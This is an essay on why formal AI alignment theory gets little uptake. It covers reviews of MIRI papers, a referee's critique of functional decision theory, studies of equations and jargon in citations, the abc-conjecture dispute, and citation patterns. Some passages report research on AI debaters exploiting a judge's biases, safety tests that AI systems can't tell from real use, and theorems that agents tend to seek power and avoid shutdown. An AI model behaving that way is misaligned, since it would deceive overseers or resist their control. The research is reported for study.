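A funder and a philosophy journal have both asked outside experts to read papers from MIRI, and many of the experts' comments are public. These comments are useful because reviewers usually finish a paper and have to give reasons for disliking it, while people who give up on a theory seldom explain why. If invented notation were the main obstacle to alignment theory, reviewers who got past it should think better of the work than people who never started.

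### Nine reviews of three papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review them. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also reviewed the papers. No outside expert reviewed logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up, and the reviews of Kosoy's unfinished draft remain private. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the other three papers, five by outsiders and four by advisers.

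The outside experts had to say whether a paper's argument was sound, what it added to earlier work, how long someone else would need to get similar results, and whether others could understand the paper and build on it. The advisers focused on whether the work could make AI safer.

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" is about a proof checker that reasons about its own proofs. Software could use one to check that a new version of itself was safe before installing it. Gödel's theorems rule out a checker that can fully vouch for itself, so the paper builds a tower of such checks, whose height depends on how many extremely large sets one assumes to exist. "Inductive Coherence" assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting known logical relations between them. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about forecasting when each result arrives after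 a delay, and the delays can grow without limit. This resembles predicting the results of longer and longer computations.

The table shows how many of each paper's three reviewers made each kind of complaint.

| Paper | Notation | Gaps in definitions or proofs | Missing or misdescribed earlier work | Doubtful importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
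| Delayed results | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

One outsider thought the paper on delayed results should have used the existing framework for the subject instead of reintroducing it "with unclear notation and definitions". An adviser said non-standard notation and terminology made the paper harder to read than necessary, but followed the results "without too much difficulty". Nate Soares, who ran MIRI and had co-written the paper, replied to the reviewers point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He agreed that the notation was more unusual than it needed to be and explained that "we aren't natives to this subfield".

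The adviser's review includes notes written while reading, which show what caused trouble. One difficulty was the word "stochastic". In this field it usually means that every outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, but the paper used it more broadly. Readers are less likely to look up a familiar word than an invented symbol, so they can miss the new meaning.

The other two papers were easier to read. The outside reviewer called the proof-checker paper "exceptionally well-written", but estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. An adviser found "Inductive Coherence" significantly better written than the average paper they reviewed for conferences.

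### A faulty proof and an overlooked example

The most serious technical criticism concerned a lemma behind the main theorem on delayed results. One step used a rule that limits the chance of a random total exceeding a fixed threshold, but the proof applied it to a threshold that was itself random, where the rule can fail. For example, a die has a one in six chance of showing at least 6, but it is certain to show at least whatever number it shows. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be fixed with considerable effort. The other outsider complained of hand-waving and pointed out that one definition referred to a subsequence without specifying which one.

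Before the reviews, Soares wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called this result incorrect. Afterwards, he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications that answered two of the reviewer's other objections. Soares didn't say whether the clarifications also dealt with the random threshold.

The two outsiders disagreed about what was already known. One listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback and said the authors had missed some and misdescribed another, which they thought applied only to bounded delays. The other thought the problem was too new to have any earlier work to build on. They also disagreed about its difficulty. The first thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results, and a month or two to write them up correctly. The second thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day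 or two.

The first reviewer also asked why the authors hadn't tried the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to whichever forecasters have done best so far. Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to defeat it. In the example, results come in long runs, each settled by one flip of a fair coin, and nobody learns any result until the run ends. After a long run of heads, the standard method gives nearly all the weight to a forecaster who always says "heads", even though the next run is just as likely to be tails. The reviewer, a specialist, hadn't recognized that this example answered the question, and a better explanation would probably have helped more than better symbols.

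### Clear papers that seemed unimportant

Reviewers could follow a paper and still doubt that it was useful. One outsider wrote that "Inductive Coherence" was clear and its theorems seemed correct, then gave five reasons why the approach wasn't very useful. One was that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. Another was that someone who has to act early can't tell how close an estimate is to its final value. A reviewer of the paper on delayed results found it "intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power to answer a question that arises because computing power is limited.

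Soares replied that he wasn't looking for practical algorithms. Solomonoff induction, the idealized learner that MIRI took as its starting point, can't run on any computer, so even a program too slow to use was progress. He agreed that neither of the two papers on probability was particularly compelling alone. One showed how to respect logical relations and the other how to learn statistical patterns. The surprise was that the obvious methods for each were incompatible, which reviewers who received only one of the papers could hardly have seen. Attempts to combine the advantages of both methods led to logical induction.

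This defence doesn't apply to the proof-checker paper, which was well written and technically difficult, and in which the reviewers found no errors. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". This adviser expected advanced AI to rely mostly on heuristics rather than reason by proving theorems. The other adviser had similar doubts but allowed that the question wasn't settled. A clearer version of the paper would not have changed the advisers' minds, because they doubted its relevance to safety.

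Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the proof-checker paper. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 for the year, after considering about $1.5 million a year. The choice of papers may have lowered the assessment, because Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff. The five papers didn't include one on a problem in game theory that Soares had listed and given at least a 40% chance of pleasing outside reviewers.

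MIRI (2016) called the reviews generally negative and most of the criticisms reasonable. It said that if the reviewers hadn't seen the papers' importance, then "our exposition is weak", or perhaps nobody could have judged that importance from the papers alone. Soares had expected a similar response to "Inductive Coherence", giving it a 20% chance of a good reception from outsiders. He predicted that most would find it well written and correct but wouldn't quite understand what problem it was meant to solve. He gave the proof-checker paper only a 10% chance, which was too pessimistic.

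Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a different reason to expect poor reviews. He thought the most useful ideas in AI safety would have simple cores, about three paragraphs long, and that any reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He may be right, but reviewers would react the same way to a trivial result, so a funder couldn't use the reaction to tell a useful idea from a trivial one.

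### A better review for a harder paper

The following October, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a much larger grant to MIRI, of $3.75 million over three years. One main reason was a "very positive review" of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in their field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

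The logical induction paper is much longer than the 16-page paper on delayed results and has far more invented notation, yet it got the better review. The obvious explanation is that its result was stronger. That review also came from just one reader, who had an interest in AI safety that the anonymous professors may not have shared. Open Philanthropy said that, on balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable. The review had mainly strengthened the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

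### A referee on functional decision theory

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, was one of the referees when Yudkowsky and Soares submitted "Functional Decision Theory" to a philosophy journal. He later published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He treated whether the theory was right separately from why he hadn't recommended the paper as it stood.

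Under causal decision theory, a leading account of rational choice, an agent considers what would happen if it chose each option. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent considers what would happen if FDT itself recommended each option. The difference matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Suppose the agent sees $1,000 in one box and $1 million in the other. An agent following causal decision theory takes both. An FDT agent takes only the million, because if FDT recommended taking both, a good predictor would have foreseen this and left the second box empty. An FDT agent likewise refuses to pay blackmail, because blackmailers who can predict a refusal will usually choose someone else.

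Schwarz called the advice of functional decision theory (FDT) to refuse blackmail "insane". He thought that someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should pay, because the threat has already been made. He also denied that FDT agents always do better. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. A causal decision theorist in his position would stay childless and have a better life.

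Schwarz didn't consider any of this a reason to reject the paper, since he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published journal papers. He objected that the exposition was unclear, inaccurate and incomplete. For much of the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote as if "what if I took one box?" and "what if FDT recommended taking one box?" were the same question. They also claimed that FDT outperforms its rivals but gave no neutral way to measure performance.

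The largest gap was that FDT didn't define which conclusions to draw from supposing a mathematical falsehood. What FDT recommends in a given situation is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it recommends something else means supposing a falsehood. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so if FDT recommended taking both boxes, it would follow both that the second box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that finding a rule for which conclusions to draw was the main open question. Schwarz asked why they didn't have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which isn't impossible. He guessed that they had a reason, though they hadn't given it.

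Schwarz also found that FDT closely resembled two earlier proposals, Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and one in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, and that the paper mentioned neither. As with program equilibrium, the authors may not have known what to search for. Schwarz also had some complaints about notation and specific passages, but he left them out of the blog post.

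Schwarz had recommended that the authors make major revisions and resubmit. But the paper had already been through one round of revision, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz thought they rejected it mainly because the presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be", and not because the authors were outsiders.

Schwarz received mixed replies. One reader thought his complaints were good, and another agreed with almost everything he wrote. A third defended FDT, arguing that a perfect predictor would never blackmail an FDT agent, so the case where the agent is ruined can't arise. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer was reliable but could be wrong. On LessWrong, someone else argued that a person receiving the threat might exist only as a hypothetical in the blackmailer's reasoning, where refusing would do no harm. Schwarz was sure that he was real and saw no argument that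 the hypothetical version mattered to his choice. The philosopher William MacAskill read up on the theory at someone's suggestion and was also "pretty negative" about it in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

The *Journal of Philosophy* published another paper on FDT, "Cheating Death in Damascus", in 2020. Soares wrote it with Benjamin Levinstein, an academic philosopher. This paper, too, says that a full account of FDT would need a theory of impossible suppositions, which it doesn't supply, so the missing definition didn't make FDT unpublishable. Levinstein's knowledge of the field may explain why this paper did better, although the two papers also had different referees.

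### What an empirical researcher wants from theory

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote an early summary of infra-Bayesianism, so he is willing to read difficult theory. In March 2026 he gave a talk in London on how theoretical work could be more useful to people who run experiments. According to the organizers' summary, FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), he argued that many theoretical proposals have little to do with how developers train and deploy AI systems. He thought theory had the most impact when it addressed topics practitioners care about, made testable predictions, offered concrete solutions, and accounted for computing costs and difficulty of implementation. The summary doesn't mention notation.

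Two other talks at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* are examples of such work. Vincent Conitzer proposed using the game theory of players with imperfect memory to design safety tests that an AI system can't distinguish from real use. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK's AI Security Institute reported that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases. A forum reader had raised the same worry about the theory of prover-estimator debate. The reader could do this because the theory's assumptions about judges were explicit enough to question.

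### The draft that would have been the best test

Experts who read the work questioned its importance much more than they criticized its notation. They also objected to missing definitions, faulty proofs and overlooked literature, but different notation would not have fixed any of these. However, the papers they read were fairly conventional, and none required readers to learn anything like the vocabulary of infra-Bayesianism.

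Kosoy's draft, "Optimal Predictors", would have been a better test. Soares predicted that most reviewers would "bounce off" it and say they couldn't understand much, while those who did understand it would find it promising. Reviews would be expected to split this way if the work was good but hard to read. Open Philanthropy reported that the draft received "very mixed reviews", but those reviews are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the unfavourable ones came from people who hadn't understood it.

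## What other fields show about notation, jargon and acceptance

Alignment theory has too few papers and readers for anyone to measure the harm done by difficult notation. There is better data from larger fields, where researchers have compared citations with the density of equations in biology papers and with the amount of jargon in papers about caves. An extreme case from mathematics is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which he published in 2012 using vocabulary he had largely invented.

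### Equations in biology

Experimental biologists depend on theory for predictions to test, yet many of them mostly cite other experimental work. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) asked whether equations were part of the reason. They compared the number of equations per page in ecology and evolution papers with how often each paper was cited. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, reported, citing press coverage, that other scientists cited the most mathematical papers about half as often as those with little or no mathematics.

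The drop in citations came from biologists who weren't theorists, whose papers cited an article 35% less for each extra equation per page. Theorists tended to cite long, equation-heavy papers more often, but not by enough to make up the difference. A theorist who asks other theorists whether a paper is readable may therefore get a misleading answer, because equations don't put those readers off.

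Equations in an appendix had no effect on citations. This is the best evidence in the study that equations themselves put readers off. If biologists were just uninterested in mathematical subjects, they should also have cited papers with equations in an appendix less. But authors who move their equations to an appendix may also be better at explaining things to experimenters, which could also explain the result.

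Fawcett and Higginson would prefer authors to keep the equations and add text explaining the assumptions and what follows from them. But leading journals want short articles, so Fawcett suggested in the University of Bristol's *Scientists struggle with mathematical details* that moving some equations to an appendix might be "the most pragmatic solution". The alignment theorists Appel and Kosoy have already tried this by putting their proofs for infra-Bayesianism in separate posts, but readers still got lost in the definitions that remained.

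In a letter to the journal, the epidemiologists Chitnis and Smith (2012) argued that readers should also make an effort to understand theory. That is fair advice for biologists, who need the theory for their own work, but less fair for a computer scientist who doesn't yet know whether a theory is useful.

Physicists have more mathematical training than most biologists, so equations might bother them less. A group of physicists looked for the same effect in their own field and disagreed with Fawcett and Higginson about the statistics and whether there was any effect.

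### Two words in an abstract

Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, studied 21,486 articles on cave research, a field that brings together biologists, geologists and others who often disagree about terms. They collected about 1,500 specialist words and acronyms from the glossaries of textbooks and review articles, then used a program to calculate what share of each title and abstract these terms made up. Papers with a larger share had fewer citations.

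Citations dropped steeply once jargon made up 1% of the abstract, according to Science's *Want other scientists to cite you?* (2021). The analysis allowed for each paper's age, and the pattern was the same in specialist and multidisciplinary journals. None of the papers with more than 450 citations had jargon in the title, according to The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021).

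In a 200-word abstract, 1% is two words. It would be surprising if two unfamiliar words did that much damage by themselves. They may instead be a sign of a narrow subject. A title that mentions "stygofauna", the animals that live in groundwater, puts off people who don't know the word, and those who do know it can see that the paper is on a subject few people study.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half the papers in a field cover narrow subjects and receive 10 citations each, while the other half cover broad subjects and receive 30. Jargon doesn't affect anyone's decision to cite, but 80% of the narrow papers use a lot of it, compared with 20% of the broad ones. The papers with a lot of jargon then average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 citations, and the others average 26. Jargon appears to reduce a paper's citations by 46%, although rewriting the abstract wouldn't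 increase them. Adjusting for the age of the papers wouldn't remove this error.

The same problem affects the count of equations, except perhaps for the result about appendices. A convincing test would be to publish the same finding in two versions and give each version to a similar group of readers. The restatement of infra-Bayesianism in the terms of learning theory comes close to such a test, but Kosoy and Appel also changed the problem and proved new theorems.

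The correlation between jargon and citations also varies in direction, and in some fields papers with more jargon receive more citations. In almost every field, though, these papers have less influence on other disciplines, which fits the finding that biologists who use equations mainly lose non-theoretical readers. Specialists share most of their jargon, and it helps them recognize work they can use. Kosoy and Appel's learning theory papers contain plenty of this shared jargon. But a term like "infradistribution" was at first unfamiliar in every field, including those of the readers most likely to want the theory. A word list taken from textbook glossaries misses such terms, because newly invented terms aren't in any textbook yet.

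### A proof in a private vocabulary

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. It compares c with the product of all the primes that divide any of the three, each used once. For 5 + 16 = 21 the product is 5 × 2 × 3 × 7 = 210, far more than 21. For 5 + 27 = 32 it is only 30. The product usually exceeds c, with only seven exceptions among the 3,044 cases where a and b are at most 100. The conjecture is that for any exponent above 1, c is larger than the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases. At an exponent of 1.02, for example, 5 + 27 = 32 is no longer an exception, because 30 to the power 1.02 is about 32.11.

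In August 2012, Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, put four papers online that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. Number theorists were eager to read them because a proof would settle many other problems in their field. The papers present what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). They run to more than 500 pages and rely on about 500 pages of his earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) reports that readers found pages of definitions followed by theorems about as long, with proofs that consisted of little more than a statement that the result followed from the definitions.

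Mathematicians held workshops on Mochizuki's theory in 2015 and 2016, but these "did not lead to acceptance", according to *easy as abc* (2022). At the first workshop, in Oxford, several of his close associates tried to explain the main ideas. Brian Conrad of Stanford University wrote afterwards that a "cloud of fog" had seemed to descend on the audience.

Within days of posting his report, Conrad received unsolicited emails from three mathematicians. Each had understood the papers up to the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, and at least two others had trouble there too. Despite its name, this corollary is the central step of the argument, and its proof takes nine pages, while most of the other proofs take a few lines.

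One of the three was Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, who later won a Fields Medal. He had read the papers soon after they appeared, when he was 24, and concluded that the proof was flawed. He mostly kept this to himself, thinking that others might find something he had missed. He wrote about it publicly only after a false rumour spread in late 2017 that a journal had accepted the papers. In a comment on a blog, he said he couldn't follow the logic of the proof beyond a particular figure.

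### The missing factor

In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix, a specialist in Mochizuki's area, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the claimed proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix (2018) concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there was no proof.

Their objection is easier to follow than the theory. Let h be the quantity Mochizuki needs to limit, and D the quantity that is supposed to limit it. Leaving out error terms, Corollary 3.12 is meant to give

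−h ≤ the average of (j·D − j²·h) over j = 1, 2, …, n.

The real argument uses a large n, but n = 2 shows how it works. The average of j is then 1.5 and the average of j² is 2.5, so −h ≤ 1.5D − 2.5h. This gives h ≤ D, which is the kind of limit Mochizuki needs.

Scholze and Stix argued that Mochizuki's reasoning supports the inequality only without the factor j². The inequality then becomes −h ≤ 1.5D − h. The h terms cancel, leaving 0 ≤ D, which places no limit on h.

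They thought the factor came from a mismatch of units. Mochizuki's argument uses several copies of the real number line and compares volumes measured on different copies. Each copy can be matched with its neighbours, but following the matches around the circle of copies in one direction gives a different unit of length from following them in the other. Making the units agree everywhere removes the factor j².

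Scholze and Stix also translated much of the vocabulary. "Initial Θ-data" is essentially an elliptic curve (a type of cubic equation) and a choice of prime number. A "Hodge theater" amounts to a copy of that curve with one point removed. The general notion of a "Frobenioid" is difficult, but they called the kind that matters here "very elementary." It amounts to a copy of the real line with a direction but no fixed unit.

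Scholze and Stix admitted that some of these were radical simplifications. They said that Mochizuki had accepted some of the simplifications and hadn't been able to convince them that the others did any harm. He replied that they had treated some objects as identical when his theory needs to keep them distinct. In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (2018), he also complained that they raised doubts "in a rather vague form without any rigorous proofs".

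The simplified version made the disagreement much easier to state, but the two sides then disagreed about whether it was accurate. An outsider can't settle that without knowing the original well enough to say what, if anything, the simplified version leaves out. Most of the people who claimed to know the original that well were close to Mochizuki.

### Publication without acceptance

In 2020 the journal of Mochizuki's own institute announced that it would publish the papers, which appeared in 2021. Mochizuki had been the journal's editor-in-chief, although editors usually withdraw from decisions about their own work. Publication changed few minds. In 2017, when the rumour spread, Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago had already described abc as "a theorem in Kyoto but a conjecture everywhere else".

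Ivan Fesenko, a supporter of the theory, said in 2018 that between 12 and 18 mathematicians had studied the proof in depth and believed it. But Conrad knew of nobody outside Mochizuki's circle who would vouch for the proof, even in private, and Matthew Emerton, also at Chicago, observed that nobody who claimed to understand it had managed to explain it to an expert who didn't. People who learn a theory from its author may all learn the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent readers.

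Kirti Joshi has since taken a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025). He argues that Mochizuki's definitions are too weak to show that there are two or more of the structures Mochizuki's proof compares. In Joshi's view, Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly concluded that many such structures can't exist. Outside attempts to explain the theory haven't brought the sides together either. The blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* discusses a 2025 report on the controversy by an author named Boyd. Mochizuki denounced the report, and one commenter on the post found it garbled.

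### Writing the argument in Lean

Two groups, one of them Mochizuki's own, are now trying to formalize the theory in Lean. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) regards Lean mainly as a way to communicate, because he thinks the logic of his theory is simple and that people have misread it. He says mathematicians won't study the papers seriously until they are confident that the theory is correct, but can't become confident without studying the papers. One reader gave up on infra-Bayesianism for much the same reason, doubting that it was worth the time.

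His plan has five stages, and in April 2026 his group was early in the first, deriving Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11. The code covered only the last part of that derivation and wasn't ready for release. It started from an intermediate result he calls "3.11.5", which doesn't appear in the original papers. He wants to divide the theory into "blackboxes" that can be connected without examining their contents. Lean can confirm that the connections are valid, but someone still has to prove any disputed claim inside a box.

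The other group is Project LANA, based at ZEN University in Japan and led by the mathematician Fumiharu Kato. It began preparing in 2023 and takes no side in the dispute. In July 2026, ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) announced an interim report. Many members still couldn't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. The IUT papers treat two calculations of the same volume as "tautologically equivalent" without clearly explaining why. LANA was suspending judgment on whether this was a real gap or whether its members had failed to understand the argument.

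The mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026) had no such doubts. He wrote in *Various and Sundry* that LANA had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had said there was a problem, and that the journal's refereeing had failed. A commenter replied with passages from LANA's report that complicate this. LANA agrees that the comparison Scholze and Stix described would ruin the proof, but thinks Mochizuki makes a different one, which depends on a compatibility condition that is "not manifestly false" but that LANA can't prove. Woit answered that this left things where they had been in 2018. LANA has at least narrowed the dispute from a whole theory to a single condition, which somebody could in principle prove or refute.

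LANA's work has taken so long because it can't translate a step that nobody has been able to explain to it, not because the mathematics is difficult. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. That proof is also long and relies on many earlier results, but number theorists understood it and the model could follow a written exposition from 1995.

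### Whether ordinary notation would have settled it

Mochizuki's vocabulary probably delayed the verdict. Because of it, many number theorists gave up before they reached the disputed step. Those who did reach it had to wonder whether they had found a gap or misunderstood a definition somewhere in hundreds of pages, so they had good reason to keep quiet. If the proof had been in ordinary notation, the readers who wrote to Conrad in 2015 might well have compared notes in 2012 or 2013. But some of the delay was social. Scholze had identified the problem early and waited about five years to say so in public.

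The dispute would almost certainly have remained even if terms such as "Hodge theater" had been given plainer names. Scholze and Stix, Joshi, and the members of LANA all worked through the vocabulary, and each still found a step that the papers don't adequately justify. For Scholze and Stix and for LANA, that step is in the proof of Corollary 3.12. Joshi places it earlier and thinks that even Theorem 3.11 lacks a complete proof.

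Some of the best mathematicians in the world read hundreds of pages of Mochizuki's work that they found unrewarding, because both he and the problem were famous. Few theories get that much effort from readers. An alignment theorist who wrote as obscurely would probably never learn where readers got stuck, because hardly anyone would read that far.

The conjecture may soon have a proof that doesn't rely on this argument. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it with a lot of help from Claude, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026). He had so far released only the formal statements, with placeholders for the proofs. Alpöge wrote that the key had been to find "the right definition", so the proof may also introduce new ideas. These needn't delay a verdict, because Lean can check the steps. The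 conjecture can be stated using only addition, multiplication and primes, so readers can tell what has been proved without learning any new terms. Alignment theorists seldom have this advantage, because their invented terms usually appear in the theorem as well as in the proof.

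## Who cites formal alignment theory

Citation records could show who uses alignment theory without a survey of readers, but measuring uptake requires reading the citing papers as well as counting them. An author who cites a theorem because a new proof depends on it is building on the result, but one who cites it because it seems wrong, or as an example in an introduction, is not. Counting the citing papers is also hard.

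### Counting papers and citations

By early 2020, AI safety had survey papers but hardly any quantitative studies of its research, a gap that *AI safety* (2020) tried to fill. That December, Riedel and Deibel published *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI stands for "transformative AI"), which listed about 360 papers that safety organizations had produced since 2016. To help donors compare the organizations, they collected citation counts from Google Scholar and divided each paper's citations equally among the organizations that had supported it. They warned that this method had "massive" drawbacks, because citations measure at best how much people discuss a paper.

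Riedel and Deibel left out any paper that its authors would probably have written even if they weren't worried about transformative AI. Even so, they found that borderline papers, such as those close to work on self-driving cars, could dominate a ranking because they had a wider audience. A list of the most cited safety papers therefore depends heavily on what the person compiling it counts as safety.

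The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, estimates on its *AI safety* page that researchers released 31,270 articles on the subject between 2017 and 2022. That is almost 90 times as many as Riedel and Deibel listed for a period only a year shorter. By December 2024 these articles had an average of 45 citations each, compared with 21 for AI articles in general. This average can't serve as a benchmark for a theorem about logical inductors, because hardly any of the 31,270 articles can be about that kind of theory. ETO had to write its own definition of AI safety because the field had no widely accepted one.

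Citation counts also vary widely around the average. Articles with American authors averaged 73 citations, and the rest averaged about 29. A few famous papers can raise the average a lot. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship, reports that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 list of practical research problems, has about 5,000 citing papers. A hundred papers cited that often would account for 16 of the 45 citations in ETO's average.

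Comparing old and new papers by citations per year requires the right starting date for each paper. Riedel and Deibel dated preprints by their first appearance and published articles by their publication. "Cheating Death in Damascus", the paper on functional decision theory, was available by 2017 but came out in a journal in 2020. If ten papers a year had cited it from 2017 on, it would have looked in 2020 like a new article with about 30 or 40 citations. Riedel and Deibel knew about this bias but left it in, because removing it would have meant looking up by hand when each published article first appeared as a preprint.

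The number of articles that could cite this work has also grown. ETO estimates that AI safety research grew by 313% between 2017 and 2022, to about four times its earlier volume. If one safety article in a thousand cites a theorem in both years, the theorem gets about four times as many citations in 2022 as in 2017, even though interest in it has not grown. Comparing papers by citations per year therefore favors recent ones.

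Some works also have several records. Logical induction has a long 2016 paper and a short 2017 one with a different title, and a search for one may miss citations of the other. The short paper's preprint record lists Garrabrant "and 14 other authors", although five people wrote it. The software apparently counted parts of their affiliations as authors.

The works in the case studies range from Tennenholtz's 2004 paper to a September 2025 preprint on natural latents. Their citation totals would mostly reflect how long each has been available and how many people work on related topics. Looking at how later papers use them is more useful.

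### A theorem in ordinary terms

The theory of power-seeking is a helpful comparison because it uses the standard language of reinforcement learning. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which usually includes not being shut down.

The proof is based on a counting argument. Suppose a robot can turn left into a single room, where it must stay, or right into a hallway that leads to three other rooms. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four rooms, and the best room is on the right in 18 of them. So an observer who knows nothing about the rewards can predict that an optimal robot will probably turn right. Turner and his co-authors count reward functions in a similar way, by swapping rewards between outcomes.

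NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper in 2021. The people who have engaged with it most closely were already interested in the risks of AI. This suggests that invented notation is not the main reason outsiders ignore alignment theory, because if it were, reinforcement learning researchers should have found this paper easy to take up.

The paper assumes that the agent finds the best possible policy, which trained systems don't do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a follow-up at NeurIPS in 2022, drops this assumption. It covers decision-makers that range from optimal to random, and finds that they tend to seek power if changing their parameters can easily redirect them towards different outcomes. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued that agents that learn their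 goals in training are likely to have power-seeking incentives, and that researchers can use those incentives to predict undesirable behaviour in new situations.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to the claim that power-seeking theorems support an argument for existential risk. He applies them to the Turner group's theorem and to a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. A citation count would include his paper as one more use of the Turner group's theorem, though he wrote it to show how little the theorem establishes.

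Turner has since become a critic too. In May 2023 he added a notice to his forum post on the result, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in reinforcement learning. He thought the follow-up paper treated rewards more realistically. People who find the theorem through a conference database won't see this notice, so they may cite the result without knowing that its first author no longer thinks it matters much.

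### What later papers take from earlier ones

Program equilibrium shows how researchers outside alignment theory use an idea that began in their own field. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, called it one of the most ingenious applications of computer science in game theory. They credited Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalizing it further. They kept Tennenholtz's problem but tried to replace his exact-copy test with programs that reason about each other's rules. The journal received their article in December 2010, put it online a year later and printed it in 2013. At that pace, some papers citing the infra-Bayesian work of 2025 may be under review now.

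Other citations of Tennenholtz are less substantial. A LessWrong reader looked through papers that cite him and found two interesting, one on "cognitive equilibrium" and one on players whose strategies leak to an opponent. Someone replied that neither seemed relevant to cooperation between programs, because they weren't about computation or programs that contain their own text. Each still counts as one citation, the same as the paper by van der Hoek and his co-authors.

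Citations of the 2018 debate paper are hard to interpret for a different reason, because the paper contains both a practical proposal and a theorem. In a talk called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic credited the paper as a main source of his team's research on debates between AI systems with a human moderator. That research depends on the proposal but not the theorem. Even a very large number of citations would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had used the paper's theory. Citations of the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate are a better test because that paper consists almost entirely of theorems.

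The table lists ten later works and what each takes from an earlier one. "Mixed" means alignment researchers wrote the paper with academics from other fields.

| Earlier work | Later work | Authors | What the later work takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz | Van der Hoek and colleagues | Outside alignment | The problem, with a new solution |
| Tennenholtz | Oesterheld | Alignment | The problem, with a sturdier program |
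| Barasz and colleagues | Critch | Alignment | The main result, extended to limited proof searches |
| Garrabrant and colleagues | Oesterheld and colleagues | Mixed | The general design |
| Garrabrant and colleagues | Appel and Kosoy | Alignment | Part of a method for setting prices |
| Infra-Bayesian posts | Aryal and colleagues | Alignment | Definitions and the update rule |
| Infra-Bayesian posts | Liell-Cock and Staton | Outside alignment | A mention |
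| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Outside alignment | The problem and the model, with new proofs |
| Earlier debate theory | Li and colleagues | Mixed | Protocols and theorems, improved |
| Turner and colleagues | Thorstad | Outside alignment | The theorem, as a target for criticism |

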